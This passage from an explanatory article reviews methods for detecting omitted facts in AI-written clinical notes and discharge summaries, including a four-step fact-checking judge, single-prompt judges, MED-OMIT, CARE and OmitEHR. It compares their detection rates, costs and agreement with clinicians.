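2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades how serious it would be to leave out each of the others. About 38 facts remain per consultation.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. The program flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

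The last step matters because a single omission barely changes the share of facts present, just as it barely changes a ROUGE score. Intact notes contained 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes reserved for testing, a threshold on this share found 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts found 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

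Having a list of facts explains only part of the improvement. When an ordinary judge received the list but still gave one overall score, its discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Checking the facts one at a time raised it to 0.79.

The second method uses a single prompt, produced by the prompt-rewriting program, with instructions to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The prompt didn't work at first because the model couldn't carry out these instructions until the researchers let it reason at length. They ran the prompt three times per note and flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two runs.

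| | Four-step system | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per run | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Suppose 150 of every 1,000 notes left out an important fact, which is about the share the same group found in its study of three commercial scribes. At these rates, the four-step system would catch 37 of the 150, miss 113 and raise 23 false alarms. The single prompt would catch 55, miss 95 and raise 53 false alarms. A doctor could deal with an alarm from the four-step system quickly because it names the missing fact, but after an alarm from the single prompt they would have to reread the note.

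Neither method reliably flags a missing statement when the note repeats the fact elsewhere. Of 57 notes that lacked the main statement but kept a full repetition, the four-step system flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. These notes still contain the fact, but in 55 of the 61 such cases in the whole benchmark, the repetition was under a different heading. Both methods would probably pass a summary that mentioned Ruth's ibuprofen change somewhere but left it out of the medication list.

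The four-step system is also much worse than ordinary judges at detecting added or altered content. Its discrimination on such content is 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single prompt, because an invented diagnosis doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital that used the four-step system would need a second judge to detect fabrications.

### Tests on real notes and with clinicians

The error rates on real notes differed from those on the benchmark. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes, and 87 of those notes had a confirmed omission.

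| | Four-step system | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| Notes without a confirmed error flagged | 22.4% | 44.2% |

Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions, because the study of the scribes had used a very strict standard for confirming an error. When the researchers used the real notes to set a new threshold for the single prompt, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others. A hospital would therefore need to test a judge on its own notes before relying on the judge's flags. The four-step system correctly flagged 45 notes, and in 34 of them it named the omission that the earlier study had confirmed.

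Clinicians have checked only a small part of this work. A physician on the research team reviewed ten notes on which the four-step system and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judgment came from which, and agreed with the four-step system every time. The same physician regraded ten of the facts that had triggered the system's flags. They thought all ten mattered clinically, but without seeing the model's grades, they called only one critical at first and six after reconsidering the context. No clinician outside the team has reviewed the judges' output.

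The four-step system also resembles the method the researchers used to build the benchmark, which could have given it an advantage. A cruder program that listed and checked facts with different prompts separated the pairs equally well, so the result is probably not specific to their system.

### The same verdict for different omissions

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in a different task. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, they tested whether LLM judges could detect when a chatbot's answer to a patient's medical question left out something important. They used three models and three kinds of scoring: a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist for each question.

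The area under the curve (AUC) here is the chance that a judge scores a random incomplete answer below a random complete one. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so the judges would have saved them almost no work. Adding worked examples made the judges call more answers incomplete, but did not make them better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones.

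The researchers also compared the reasons judges and clinicians gave for rating an answer incomplete. When both gave that rating, they identified the same omission in only 24.6% of cases, and their reasons were entirely different in 30.2%. For example, when a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights, the clinician wanted the answer to warn her about weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge instead identified missing advice on when to stop exercising and which medical conditions would make it unsafe. A developer who used the judge's comments to improve the chatbot would not have added the clinician's warning.

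This is harder than checking a summary because there is no source record from which to list the facts, so the judge has to work out what a good answer would contain. For answers where a model had to write the checklist itself, the AUC was about 0.5, so checking items one by one doesn't help if the list has the wrong items. The comparison of reasons is less certain than the other results because DeLucia and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 Mini, decide whether each pair of reasons matched. For one of the two datasets, a model also decided which answers met the clinicians' criteria.

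### MED-OMIT and the effect on diagnosis

Any detector of omissions needs a standard for which facts matter. In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues at Curai Health (2023) judged a fact's importance by how much it would affect the diagnosis. They applied this method to the part of a consultation note that records the patient's symptoms and history.

GPT-4 first lists the facts in the conversation and checks which ones the note leaves out, counting a fact as omitted even if only part of it is missing. It then lists up to ten possible diagnoses and grades each fact by its importance to them. The note loses 1 point for each omitted fact that is critical, 0.5 for each that is important and 0.1 for any other.

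In the paper's main example, a 49-year-old woman is tired and dizzy. The note omits that her hemoglobin is low (1 point), that her heart function is slightly reduced (0.5), and three less relevant facts (0.1 each), including that she ate two cheeseburgers on a trip. The omissions total 1.8 points. A plain count would give the cheeseburgers the same weight as the low hemoglobin.

A second calculation heavily penalizes omitting a fact that is the only clue to an unlikely diagnosis. For each diagnosis, the model groups the facts that support or contradict it through the same bodily process. If a group has n facts, the penalty for omitting one is 1/n. Fever, chills and headache might all indicate inflammation, so the penalty for omitting one would be a third of a point, because a doctor could still infer the inflammation from the other two. If eating lettuce were the only clue to a *Listeria*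 infection, the penalty for omitting it would be a full point. Each omitted fact receives the higher of its two penalties.

Three doctors checked 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on its importance. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement because GPT-4's grade was already filled in and the doctors only had to change it if they disagreed. They also judged only facts that GPT-4 listed, so the test could not measure how many it failed to list.

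For summaries written by GPT-4, ROUGE and BERTScore did not correlate significantly with the number of omissions or their total weight. For the weaker GPT-3.5, summaries with higher scores tended to have slightly fewer omissions. This fits the earlier evidence that overlap is most informative when systems leave out a lot.

Weighting facts by their effect on the diagnosis is sensible for a patient's history but works poorly for a discharge summary. By the time Ruth goes home, the team knows she has a bleeding ulcer. The decision to stop her ibuprofen is the fact her GP most needs, but it would hardly change the list of possible diagnoses, so MED-OMIT could give it the lowest weight, 0.1.

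### CARE and a limit on missed omissions

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to control how many omissions a detector misses. It shows the reviewer sentences from the source record that seem both important and absent from the summary.

GPT-5 mini rates each source sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage in the summary. For importance, "essential" counts as 1, "relevant" as 0.5 and "not relevant" as 0, and the program averages the five ratings. It turns the coverage ratings into an omission score in the same way, with a higher score meaning that more of the sentence is missing. If the sentence about Ruth's ibuprofen were rated "essential" in four runs and "relevant" in one, its importance would be 0.9. If all five runs rated it as completely missing, its omission score would be 1. CARE shows a sentence only if both scores reach their thresholds.

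To set the thresholds, the developer needs a sample of documents with known omissions. In the study, the larger GPT-5 model labelled the omissions. The program tests pairs of thresholds and keeps those that, with 95% confidence, would miss no more than 15% of a document's omissions on average. It then picks the pair that gives the reviewer the fewest sentences to read.

The importance and coverage thresholds have to be set together. When the researchers set the importance threshold and then added a coverage filter without recalibrating, the filter removed real omissions, and the share missed rose to between 19% and 50%. When they set both together, the average share missed on new documents was 2% to 10%, depending on the document type.

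This leaves reviewers of long records with a lot to read. In a private collection of discharge summaries, CARE showed them 236 of the 359 sentences in an average record. One reason is that GPT-5 had labelled 61% of the source sentences as omissions, more than a doctor could have fitted into summaries with about a tenth as many sentences as the records. The limit is also an average, so CARE still failed to show at least one omission in 56% to 94% of documents in the three collections of long documents, and the missed omission could be one like the ibuprofen change.

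Two clinicians independently labelled 46 documents to check GPT-5's labels. On hospital stays, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians about omissions nearly as well as they agreed with each other (F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.85). Both scores were lower on consultations (0.66 and 0.72). CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions in the consultations by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the 15% limit. The guarantee therefore holds only for the definition of an omission that the developer used to set the thresholds.

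Three clinicians also carried out 75 reviews, with and without CARE. Without it, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. With it, they highlighted 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. The share rose to 79.0% when it included omissions that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. Reviews took no longer with CARE. When a model checked the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without CARE.

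GPT-5 judged the importance of facts using one human-written summary of each case as a guide. If the doctor who wrote that summary had forgotten to mention the ibuprofen change, GPT-5 could have labelled it unimportant, and the thresholds would then allow CARE to miss similar facts in other patients' records.

### OmitEHR and past summaries

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of past summaries instead of one. Its system learns what matters from what hospital doctors chose to write down.

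The researchers analyzed 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 internal medicine stays at one academic medical center. They used GPT-5 mini to compare each sentence with the doctor's brief hospital course. The model classified 5.9% of the sentences as stated directly in the doctor's text, 30.5% as related to something in it, and 63.5% as absent. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict from the notes alone which sentences a doctor would use.

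For a new patient, this model ranks every sentence in the notes. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the top 100 and flags any that are missing as possible omissions. Checking one summary takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. A longer record adds little to the cost, because the language model never checks more than 100 sentences.

To evaluate the system, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write summaries of 25 stays. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each summary, and ten more from a comparison system in which GPT-5 mini rated the importance of every sentence. They had the full notes and did not know which system had produced each list.

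| Omissions confirmed per summary, out of ten candidates | OmitEHR | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR did better by either standard. It found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries, compared with 12 for the comparison system. But the clinicians agreed on only half of the omissions that at least one of them had confirmed. Kappa was 0.43 on OmitEHR's candidates and 0.18 on the comparison system's. The clinicians usually rejected candidates because they thought them not important enough.

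The clinicians saw only sentences that a system had picked out as possible omissions. The researchers did not mix in sentences that were unimportant or already covered, so they couldn't measure how often the clinicians would wrongly confirm an omission. A model had also written a short explanation of each candidate's background, which may have influenced the clinicians' judgments. These problems affected both systems, so they cast more doubt on the figure of 5.64 than on the difference between the systems.

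The study also doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR misses. To measure that, clinicians would have had to read whole records, at about 580 sentences per stay. In a separate test, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of the sentences the doctors had used directly or indirectly. OmitEHR never checks sentences outside the top 100, so it can't report them as missing.

OmitEHR learns from thousands of summaries, which protects it from doctors' occasional mistakes. If one doctor forgets to mention a stopped drug but most others include such changes, the model can still learn that these changes matter. But it can't correct for information that doctors regularly leave out, which may include the reasons for medication changes. The more often a hospital's doctors omit these reasons, the lower OmitEHR will rank a sentence explaining why Ruth needs omeprazole, and the less likely it is to detect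 that an AI summary has left the reason out.
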